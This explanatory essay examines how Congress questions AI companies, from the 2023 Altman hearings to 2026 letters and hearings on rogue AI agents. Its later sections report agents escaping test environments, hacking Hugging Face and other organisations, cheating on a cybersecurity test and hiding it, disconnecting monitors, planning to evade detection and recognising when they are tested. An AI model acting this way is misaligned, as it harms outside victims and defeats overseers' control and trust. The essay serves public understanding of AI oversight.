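A witness made the clearest factual correction at the May hearing. Senator Josh Hawley said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed their letter, told him this was "not quite correct". Marcus said that about 27,000 people had signed, and that the letter called for a pause only on systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's best model, and for more research on making AI safe.

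Hawley then asked whether Marcus endorsed the six-month pause. Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted companies to wait to release models to something like 100 million people until they had made a good case for safety, but he was not sure they had to stop training the next model. He later told Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic and that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

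This was valuable because it showed how little one can learn from a signature. Anyone counting names would have counted Marcus as a supporter of the pause. Bengio, Russell and Amodei had signed the extinction statement, which raises the same difficulty, but no senator asked them in July what they had meant by signing.

The exchange about Altman's worst fears was less successful. Blumenthal read out a sentence he attributed to Altman that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which he called his own "biggest nightmare", and when he asked what Altman's was, Altman talked about jobs.

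Marcus stepped in again, saying he didn't know whether he was allowed to. He said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley took over the questioning.

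The senators learned that Altman feared something worse than unemployment, but not what it was. Nobody asked him to describe one of the ways it could happen, to say how likely it was or to confirm that he still believed the sentence Blumenthal had read. Under the Supreme Court's *Bronston* decision, the questioner is responsible for noticing an incomplete answer. Here another witness noticed it, and Altman's second answer was still vague.

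Ten weeks later Bengio, also under oath, told the same subcommittee that Altman had said the technology "could go terribly wrong". Altman had used the weaker word "quite". The slip is small, and Bengio may have remembered the sense of the remark rather than its wording. But Altman wasn't there to correct it, as Marcus had been when Hawley misdescribed the letter, and the published record has no correction.

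Senators can also ask questions that take the danger for granted. John Kennedy told the May witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, then asked each of them for two or three reforms. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. It makes sense for a legislator to ask what to do if a danger is real, but the witnesses' silence about Kennedy's assumption doesn't show that they agreed with it.

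Near the end of the almost three-hour hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk" and that he did not think AI had reached that stage. Earlier he had used 50 years as an example of how far off AGI might be. In July, Blumenthal spoke of a couple of years and did not mention the 50-year figure his subcommittee had heard in May.

### Is sincerity evidence of risk?

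Near the end of the May hearing, Altman said that Congress should also spend time on the dangers of more capable systems. Marcus, who was sitting next to him, then added "for the record" that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey.

The remark carries some weight because Marcus was a critic of OpenAI and had less reason than a colleague would to flatter Altman. He had said in his opening statement that OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft" and that "humanity has taken a back seat".

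Even so, people are poor at judging honesty from someone's manner. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed studies in which more than 24,000 participants judged whether someone was lying, and found that they were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A chief executive who regularly speaks in public may be harder to read than most. Readers of the transcript can't judge the witness's manner for themselves, since they have only Marcus's word for what he saw.

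If Marcus was right that Altman was sincere, then Altman believed that AI could do great harm, but a member of Congress still had to decide how good his judgement was. Sincere experts often disagree about AI. Hinton and Bengio could honestly disagree about whether researchers already had the ingredients for human-level AI, but at least one of them had to be wrong.

An executive's sincerity helps to rule out the possibility that he is exaggerating a warning for commercial reasons. A member of Congress who is certain of his honesty can give his judgement its full weight, but she has no reason to give it more, however moved he seems. To put more weight on the warning, she would need to know what he has seen that she has not, such as test results.

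Marcus was also vouching for fears that Altman had barely described. Altman's phrase "significant harm to the world" could mean human extinction or a ruined election. Altman may have been just as sincere when he told the senators that he was "very optimistic" about future jobs, but his optimism was no stronger evidence than his fears were.

### Outside submissions

People who never testify can also get their claims into the hearing record. Senate committees may print letters, research and other documents alongside the transcript. A committee can include a document without anyone checking, summarising or reading it.

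The Senate Judiciary Committee's print of the May hearing includes ten outside documents that Blumenthal submitted, among them letters from the AI company Stability AI, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and a member of the union at Google's parent company. Another is an April 2023 report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Nobody mentioned the report during the hearing, but it takes up roughly 1,266 pages of the print, about 45 times as many as the three witnesses' prepared statements combined. The contents list shows it starting on page 190 and the next document starting on page 1456.

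Other committees print outside documents too, usually on a smaller scale. The record of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's AI hearing of 8 March 2023 includes statements from the research institute Data & Society and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Accepting written material from groups that aren't testifying is useful because a committee's leaders choose the witnesses and may leave out whole schools of thought. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a six-month pause, had no witness at the May hearing but got a memorandum into the record. A group that considered the fears in the letter absurd could have submitted one too.

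Nobody cross-examines a written submission, which is its weakness. The engineers' association IEEE-USA dated its letter 22 May, six days after the hearing, while Blumenthal was still keeping the record open, so no witness could have responded to it at the hearing. A later writer can truthfully say that a claim "appears in the Senate hearing record" even if no senator has ever looked at the page.

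A few words in a witness's statement can get a proposal more public discussion than a thousand pages in an appendix. In his July statement, Russell proposed requiring companies to be able to shut down an AI system and all its copies, an idea he took from older guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Blumenthal noticed this "obligation" and asked about it at the hearing, and Amodei said it made "a lot of sense".

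### Posting, correcting and printing the transcript

The Senate requires a transcript or recording of a hearing to be posted within 21 business days. For the two 2023 hearings, that deadline fell on 15 June and 23 August. A video meets the requirement, so an official transcript can come much later.

The official transcripts of both hearings took months to appear. The title page of the May transcript gives the year as 2024, and the Government Publishing Office digitally signed the July file on 8 April 2024, more than eight months after the hearing. Hendrix had published an unofficial, lightly edited transcript of the July hearing after four days. Until the official versions appeared, anyone quoting the witnesses had to use a transcript like his, the video or the written statements. Under Senate rules, committees are expected only to make "every reasonable effort" to print hearings on a bill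 before the full Senate debates it.

Senate Rule XXVI has no equivalent of the House's limits on correcting a transcript, so the practice depends on the committee. The Judiciary Committee's printed transcripts seem close to word for word. The May volume keeps Blumenthal's slip that Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator from "1914—I'm sorry, 2014". Some apparent transcription errors also survived, including "AI is not you", where the senator almost certainly said "new".

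A witness who regrets a forecast has to correct it in a separate document. Blumenthal kept the record open for one week in May and two weeks in July. Members' written questions, which Altman later answered, give witnesses another chance to make a correction. The original words stay in the record, many pages away from the correction.

In the official July file, the witnesses' written statements are images of pages with no searchable text, so a reader who searches it for "extinction" will find Blumenthal's two uses of the word and miss Russell's. What the witnesses wrote is easier to find in the separate downloads on the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page.

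## Questions for the record and letters from members

Written questions free senators from the time limits of a live hearing. They also give witnesses time to look up facts and their lawyers time to choose the wording.

### How written follow-up works

The chair usually announces at the end of a hearing how long the record will stay open. Chairs on the House Energy and Commerce Committee usually give members ten business days to send questions and ask witnesses to answer within ten more. Committee staff send the questions to the witnesses and collect the answers. Altman addressed his answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing clerk.

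Members can submit written questions without attending the hearing. Senator Thom Tillis sent Altman three questions, though he sat on the full Judiciary Committee and not on the subcommittee that heard Altman. The committee does not list him as present that day. Of the 13 senators who attended, the committee printed written questions from only three: Blumenthal, John Kennedy and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee.

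A company's lawyers and policy staff usually draft the answers for the witness to approve. Altman's letter switches between "I" and "we" and repeats one long passage, which suggests that someone assembled it from prepared text. A team can supply details that a chief executive doesn't know from memory. But an answer written this way is poor evidence of what the executive himself believes, which matters a lot when the answer is a forecast.

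Neither chamber has a general rule requiring witnesses to answer written questions, fully or at all. Presidential nominees have a strong reason to reply because senators can delay their confirmation votes. A witness at a legislative hearing who doesn't reply risks only losing some goodwill and leaving an embarrassing gap in the printed hearing record. A committee could subpoena the answer if its leaders thought the matter worth a confrontation.

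Publication can be slow. Altman replied on 22 June 2023, 37 days after the hearing, and the committee put his letter on its website. By the time the printed volume came out, OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework, a new policy for classifying dangerous models, so part of the letter was out of date.

### Altman's answers to Kennedy

Kennedy came closest to asking about catastrophe. He asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and a specific list of the tests a model had to pass before release.

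Altman (2023) answered the first request in *Questions for the Record* by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and how the company tested for them. He told Kennedy which pages covered the safety challenges, evaluations and countermeasures. The card takes up 60 pages of the printed hearing, compared with 11 for Altman's own answers.

The card was the most useful thing Altman sent. In it, OpenAI reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. The result is reassuring, though OpenAI noted that the group had not tested the final version. It bears directly on the self-copying test Altman had recommended at the hearing.

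But the card was not the list Kennedy had asked for. Its "concise list" names safety challenges, such as disinformation and cybersecurity, and readers have to work out which tests were used for each. The card also covers only one model. OpenAI had already published it that March, so the answer put it into the Senate's record but added no new results.

Kennedy asked which tests a model must pass. Altman gave newer information but did not list the tests. He said that models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones went to a safety board, which could carry out further analysis or tell employees to do so. Models similar to those already released did not go to the board, though they might still go through other evaluations.

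Altman wrote that OpenAI "will sometimes set specific targets", such as a model refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times, he wrote, the company used qualitative criteria, such as whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it believed was safe enough. He did not give a percentage or name a category, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a model had met the company's standard.

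This answer is defensible. In 2023 researchers had no agreed thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Altman called his account a snapshot of a process that OpenAI was "constantly refining". An accurate description of an unsettled process is better than a neat list that the company doesn't follow. Altman's claim about the safety board could also be checked. Kennedy could have asked who sat on the board and whether it had ever delayed a model, but the printed record contains no second round of questions.

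### The passage that appears twice

Kennedy also asked which factors Congress should consider when writing AI laws. Durbin asked which "specific guardrails and/or regulations" Altman supported. Both senators received the same five paragraphs, about 400 words, with nothing added for Durbin.

The two questions overlap, so it is at least consistent for Altman to give different senators the same answer. The passage does propose registration, disclosure and licensing for the most capable future models. Licensed companies might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. But Durbin had asked for specifics, and Altman did not say how to define the models that would need a licence, even though that definition would determine whether the law applied to anyone.

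The passage also offers an implicit reassurance when it compares future models with "models that have been previously shown to be safe". Altman did not identify those models or say who had shown them to be safe. If he meant GPT-4, the enclosed card is weak support for the claim, because OpenAI describes the model's remaining risks in it at length. An advocate who wrote of "models previously shown to be dangerous" should give the senators the same details.

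A written recommendation is easy to compare with what the witness asks for later. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Altman came to Washington in June 2026 and urged Congress to fund AI testing and not to require approval of models. That is hard to reconcile with the licensing he supported in 2023. He may have changed his mind, so this doesn't make his earlier answer false, but a senator could show him both texts and ask why they differ.

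### Which answers could anyone check?

Altman answered ten numbered questions. The table covers the seven that show the range best.

| Question | What Altman supplied | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: dangerous-capability evaluations | The GPT-4 System Card, with page references | The tests and results in the card |
| Kennedy: tests before release | Two kinds of review; examples of criteria | Whether the safety board existed and what it decided, with OpenAI's help |
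| Tillis: records of copyrighted training data | OpenAI "keeps records"; two main public sources | The sources in part; the records only with OpenAI's help |
| Durbin: protecting children | Age limits; no advertising; a named tool for finding abuse images | The product and its terms of use |
| Durbin: guardrails | The five paragraphs Kennedy received | Nothing beyond the answer to Kennedy |
| Durbin: liability | Principles for dividing responsibility | Very little |
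| Blumenthal: paying creators | Examples of artists using AI; a licence with Shutterstock | The examples and the licence |

The answers with the most checkable facts were mostly about subjects other than catastrophe. Altman told Durbin that OpenAI did not sell advertisements, which anyone using ChatGPT could see. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. His statement was true in 2023, but quoting it today without the date would mislead people.

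Careful wording can also make an answer sound broader than it is. Altman told Blumenthal that OpenAI's systems "are not designed to repeat or even store" the content used to train them. Researchers had already shown that language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Both statements can be true, because a system can do things it was not designed to do. Similarly, a company asked about danger could write that it had not designed a model to escape its controls, without saying whether the model was able to.

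The senators who wrote to Altman asked ten questions, which covered tests, artists, children and liability. None of them asked about his worst fear, which he had left vague at the hearing. Written follow-up was the obvious place to ask what he meant by "significant harm to the world" and how likely he thought it was.

### Marcus's answers and the July hearing

Marcus also answered written questions from Blumenthal, Durbin and Kennedy. His answers fill six pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, a little over half the length of Altman's, and have no attachment. Christina Montgomery of IBM answered Durbin and Blumenthal in three pages. As an academic outside the AI companies, Marcus could offer arguments and published evidence but had no internal tests to report, so the Senate depended on the company whose product was in question for the facts Kennedy wanted.

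Witnesses also answer written questions separately, normally without seeing one another's answers before they file. At the hearing, Marcus could interrupt when Altman's reply missed the point. In the written round, nobody with Marcus's knowledge had the chance to tell Kennedy that the answer listed safety challenges rather than tests.

The printed volume contains no written questions to the July 2023 witnesses or answers from them, though senators may have written to them privately. A senator could have used a single written question to ask Amodei for the success rate missing from his testimony.

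### The letters of August 2026

Members of Congress can also write to a company without holding a hearing. They did so in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three organisations, the first in April.

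Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic on 10 August. Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California led both groups. They gave the companies two weeks to reply and asked them to publish their detailed logs of what the agents had done.

The Democrats were in the minority, and Stanciuc notes that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Their letters did not come from a committee, so a false reply would be harder to prosecute than a lie to a committee investigation.

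These questions were much more precise than the ones senators had sent Altman in 2023. The letter to OpenAI from Representative Casar (2026) and his colleagues contains 23 numbered questions, many in several parts. The members asked when the agent got internet access, when OpenAI first learned of the attack, and how the company had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom". Because they asked for a date, readers can see whether the answer gives one.

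The sharpest question went to Anthropic, which had classified its incidents as operational failures rather than failures of alignment (of the model's goals and conduct), on the grounds that the models had believed their internet access was simulated. Its evidence was the reasoning the models had written out during the tests. Representative Casar (2026) and his colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and they asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way. They were questioning the inference behind a claim, which senators seldom did at the 2023 hearings.

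A letter from a committee's leaders carries more weight because the chair can call a hearing if a company is unhelpful. A week earlier, the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). However, a private briefing usually produces no public record.

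### What the companies sent back

Both companies replied to the House Democrats. Representative Casar's office published the replies on 2 September through links in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

| Letter | Questions | Due | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats to OpenAI, 10 August | 23 | 24 August | 31 August; published, without logs |
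| House Democrats to Anthropic, 10 August | 17 | 24 August | 24 August; published, without logs |
| Casar's follow-up letters to both, 2 September | Those still unanswered, and some new ones for Anthropic | 15 September | Unconfirmed |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, 9 September | 7 | 24 September | Unconfirmed |

The public could read these replies within nine days, whereas Altman's answers took months to print. But Casar's office hosted them as files on Google Drive, which is less durable than a volume from the Government Publishing Office.

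OpenAI told the Democrats that it would monitor its agents' actions more closely, had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, and was building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, according to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *解决模型失控 OpenAI称正开发AI系统自动终止功能* (2026). For now, people do this work: an automatic alert goes to researchers and engineers, who pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). An auditor could check that time limit against the company's records, and Altman's 2023 letter lacks this kind of detail.

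For much of the rest, OpenAI pointed to existing documents, as Altman had done with the System Card. These included a conference presentation, a company blog post, and an investigation by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) drew far more alarming facts from the published reports than the House Democrats had known in August. Their first letter had described a single agent loose for more than four days. According to the reports, roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests had continued.

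Referring members to a good technical report is useful, and often better than sending a paragraph from a policy office, unless the report doesn't cover the question. Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open. OpenAI had not stated how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, and in a footnote to its reply it mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. It had not explained how it had classified the models, nor had it described the reported cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

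Anthropic met the deadline, but Casar (2026) complained that it had not fully answered most of the questions. The company wrote that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this without the logs. He was right that the claim needed support, but a critic would also need the logs to show that the safeguards would have failed.

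Companies have good reasons not to publish every log, since the files could contain victims' data or show attackers how to exploit unpatched software. A simple count of escapes would reveal neither, so Casar's complaint is strongest on that point. His weakest criticism is that neither company committed to guardrails that "guarantee no recurrence". No honest company could promise that, so not making the promise shows very little about either of them.

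Some answers appeared outside the correspondence. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that its three incidents were the only ones, and by 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic had first called the incidents operational failures, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The House Democrats' doubts about the original classification were therefore well founded, though their letters may not have caused the reclassification.

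The Democrats had also asked OpenAI about gaps in its monitoring. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of testing with deep access to the company. It reported that when the testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Outside testers with access could discover this themselves, but members writing letters had to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

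In another letter at the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's model work in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Claims inside the questions

Members' questions can also contain claims. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* covers letters that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee sent to OpenAI on 9 September. In a letter to Altman that day, Senator Blumenthal (2026) made a page and a half of allegations before asking seven questions. He wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked for a list of every site the agents had used and an explanation of how the company had failed to notice.

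Blumenthal's sources vary in quality. He cites METR's investigation for the agents' message board and their plans to evade detection. His source for the suggestion that agents had misused still more websites is a thread on Hacker News, a discussion forum where anyone can post. The thread may be right, and he writes only of "indications", but few readers would check the footnote and see how weak the source is.

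The two Democrats also described the same investigation differently. Senator Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data on only one week of the operation. Casar had written a week earlier that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal's source may have confused the length of the visit with the length of the period examined, or the two accounts may refer to different data. Members write letters without taking an oath or facing hostile questions, so readers should check a letter's premises as carefully as the company's reply.

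## When a company declines to testify

Most witnesses at AI hearings testify voluntarily, at a committee's invitation. An invitation has no legal force, so declining one is not a crime. AI companies often accept. Anthropic's Logan Graham did in December 2025, and a Google executive testified under oath at a June 2026 House hearing, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not attend Senator Josh Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents attacking outside systems. The main example was a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hawley said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress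 in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but a committee can subpoena a witness it badly wants to hear from.

### How a committee compels a witness

Senate Rule XXVI lets every standing committee and subcommittee subpoena witnesses and documents, and House Rule XI gives House committees the same power. A House subpoena requires a majority vote with a majority of committee members present, but a committee can delegate the power to its chair, and many do. Senate committees more often require the chair to get the ranking member's consent or win a committee vote.

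Hawley might have found it easier to get consent from the ranking member, Democrat Andy Kim, than votes from his fellow Republicans. Kim said at the hearing that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough, while the Republicans mostly talked about keeping up with China.

The threat of a subpoena often persuades executives to testify. In October 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee voted to subpoena the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter, who then agreed to appear voluntarily. The Senate Judiciary Committee had to issue subpoenas to the heads of Discord, Snap and X for a January 2024 hearing on child safety, and all three testified.

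Ignoring a subpoena can be a crime. To convict someone of contempt of Congress under 2 U.S.C. § 192, a prosecutor must prove that:

- a committee acting within its authority summoned the person to testify or produce documents;
- the person deliberately failed to comply, or appeared and refused to answer;
- in the case of a refusal, the question was pertinent to the subject of the inquiry.

The penalty is a fine and between one and twelve months in jail.

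Pertinence is a stricter test in a criminal trial, where the court makes its own judgement, than when a committee is deciding what to put in its record. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a union organiser's conviction for refusing to answer a House committee's questions, because the committee had not made clear what subject they concerned. A question about human extinction would easily be pertinent to an inquiry into catastrophic AI risk. A witness who refused to answer it would have a better defence if the committee had announced an inquiry into one hacking incident.

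The committee reports the refusal to the full House or Senate, which normally votes on whether to refer the case to a federal prosecutor as contempt of Congress. The Justice Department then decides whether to seek an indictment. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, both former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The department declined to charge two other Trump aides whom the House had also held in contempt. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private witness to comply.

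The closest recent precedent for a chief executive refusing to testify is the case of Ralph de la Torre, the head of the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care. The Senate HELP Committee subpoenaed him in 2024 after he declined to testify voluntarily. He did not appear, and the committee heard from nurses who had worked at his hospitals. The Senate then voted unanimously to refer him for prosecution, its first criminal contempt referral since 1971, but this did not get senators his testimony.

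### When a witness can refuse to answer

De la Torre's lawyers had cited the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give answers that could help convict them of a crime. The protection applies in Congress as well as in court if the witness reasonably fears prosecution. It belongs only to people, and neither a company nor its executives can use it to withhold the company's records.

An executive who kept a test running after security alerts might have a plausible reason to invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, because breaking into computers without permission can be a federal crime. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified on 30 September, noted that prosecutors may struggle to prove intent when an AI agent does the hacking. But a witness doesn't have to be guilty, or likely to be convicted, to use the privilege. A witness would find it much harder to invoke the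 privilege to avoid giving a forecast, since an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone would rarely incriminate the person who gives it.

Congress can override a refusal by granting immunity. Two-thirds of the full committee must approve, and a court then orders the witness to answer. Prosecutors cannot use the answers, or anything they learn from them, except to prosecute the witness for lying. Immunity can therefore make it harder to convict the witness of other crimes. In the Iran–Contra affair, appeals courts overturned the convictions of Oliver North and John Poindexter partly because their immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at their trials.

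Altman did not have to invoke anything, because he had only received an invitation. His absence is therefore not evidence that he feared prosecution.

### Why the minority party can rarely compel anyone

House Democrats wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, on 10 August 2026, the same day they wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. "The CEOs of the largest AI companies should answer questions under oath," they said in the letter, which Rep. Casar's office published. They also wanted the public to hear from independent experts. They proposed that the hearings cover the causes of the recent incidents, any negligence by the companies and the rules that would prevent a repeat.

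They had to ask Johnson because Republicans controlled the committees. Stanciuc reported that Johnson had already met Altman in June, had called the meeting productive and favoured light regulation. Whether he answered the letter is unconfirmed, and no report of a House hearing with the chief executives had appeared by early December. Johnson and President Trump met AI executives privately on 29 September. The White House said the executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

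A minority can propose a subpoena at a committee meeting, but it wins the vote only if members of the majority are absent or change sides. Three Republicans changed sides in July 2025, when a House subcommittee voted to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The month before, Democrats at an AI hearing tried to subpoena Elon Musk about his work in the government, but Republicans suspended the vote and later blocked the motion. The printed House record includes an image of the attendance when the vote was suspended, which Representative Jasmine Crockett submitted.

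Rapallo (2026) points out in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that arguments about what a minority can do often lack detail about its tools. One statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request information from federal agencies. The statute does not cover private companies, so a minority investigating OpenAI has to rely on letters, willing witnesses and publicity. The minority gains subpoena power if it wins a majority at the next election.

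### What the witnesses knew on 30 September

Hawley was in the majority and could hold his hearing without Altman. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's page lists five witnesses. Three discussed how advanced AI systems behave: Chris Painter, president of METR, which tests AI models; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Ohm discussed the law, and Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos discussed attacks on utilities. According to a photo caption in Roll Call, all five were sworn in.

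Painter came closest to giving firsthand evidence of the incident. In his written statement, which METR published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed the need for factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". METR had sent investigators to OpenAI, but Painter was not one of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for Redwood Research. Painter was reporting the findings of investigators who had depended on OpenAI for access.

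Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that some of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He said the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. He added that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. Investigators can look in records for the counts and the attempts to hide the cheating. Any claim about the agents' overall goal is an interpretation of those records, which another investigator could read differently.

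Hobbhahn mixed his field's research with facts from the companies. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), his post about the hearing, he repeated Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. He drew on research when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months" and explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

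Kokotajlo relied most on other people's knowledge of the companies. He had left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the attack. In his opening remarks, which he posted as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told the senators that there had been several "rogue swarms" of agents and at least one had "seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure". He also quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who had written that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". Selsam was not at the hearing to explain the basis for his prediction.

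| Claim | Witness | Basis | What a company witness could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test | Painter | An outside investigation that OpenAI allowed | Records from other tests |
| Several swarms went rogue, and one badly compromised OpenAI's systems | Kokotajlo | Secondhand; he left in 2024 | A confirmation or a denial, and a count |
| Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development | Hobbhahn, in his post | Anthropic's own figure | What "leads" means and how staff measured it |
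| Part of one model's reasoning was not fully understandable | Hobbhahn | Research on an OpenAI model in 2025 | Whether newer models do the same |
| Companies could fully automate AI research within two years | Hobbhahn | Forecast | Internal plans and forecasts |
| AI research has about a 50 percent chance of being automated by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo | Personal probability | Internal plans and forecasts |

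Kokotajlo's forecast has a date and a 50 percent probability, so people will be able to check whether the event happened, though one outcome cannot prove the probability right or wrong. He called putting AI systems in charge of making their successors "a recipe for disaster" but gave no probability for the disaster.

Kokotajlo said that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. If he is right, his warning becomes harder to disprove, because a company cannot answer it with good test results. The worry is reasonable, and Hobbhahn shared it, but a committee that accepted it would need some other evidence that could count in a company's favour. Kokotajlo did offer a test of a different claim, the companies' promise to slow down. If they meant it, he said, the trend in their progress towards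 automating AI research would bend downwards.

### What Altman's absence cost

Nobody at the hearing could answer for OpenAI or correct its critics. Senators missed the chance to ask an executive under oath whether Kokotajlo was right about the other swarms. If he was wrong, a damaging error went into the record without a reply.

Outside investigators can reconstruct events from the records they see, but they often cannot say why managers made a decision. Hawley had called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it detected rogue behaviour. An executive could have explained who made that decision and what they knew, or given an innocent reason for it. The senators also could not ask about incidents that the investigators had not examined. Kokotajlo compared METR's position to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

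Hawley's timetable widened the gap. In his letter of 9 September, he asked Altman to answer 16 detailed questions and provide documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He held the hearing the day before that deadline. If senators had already had Altman's answers, they could have asked Painter whether those answers matched what his colleagues had found.

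Whether OpenAI met the deadline is unconfirmed, and no subpoena had been reported by early December. The clearest result so far is that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced plans for a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on AI developers whose agents are responsible for hacking (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

### What outsiders added

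METR doesn't sell the model it investigated, so Painter had less reason than an OpenAI executive to make the incident sound minor. His colleagues' report also runs to 91 pages, far more than a chief executive could cover in an afternoon. OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing so much detail, which Platformer noted it had no legal duty to do. It also published its own technical report the same week as the outside analysis, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), so readers could compare the two.

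Outsiders could contribute much more when they had access. The week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Senator Maria Cantwell discussed it at a hearing with Asad Ramzanali, a Vanderbilt policy expert, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He could argue for federal testing, but he had not investigated the attack. By September, Painter could describe what the agents had written to one another.

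That access depended on OpenAI's permission. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. An investigator might be polite to the company in order to be let in again, or dramatic in order to get attention. Nothing suggests that either motive affected METR's findings, but a body with legal powers would not need the company's goodwill for access.

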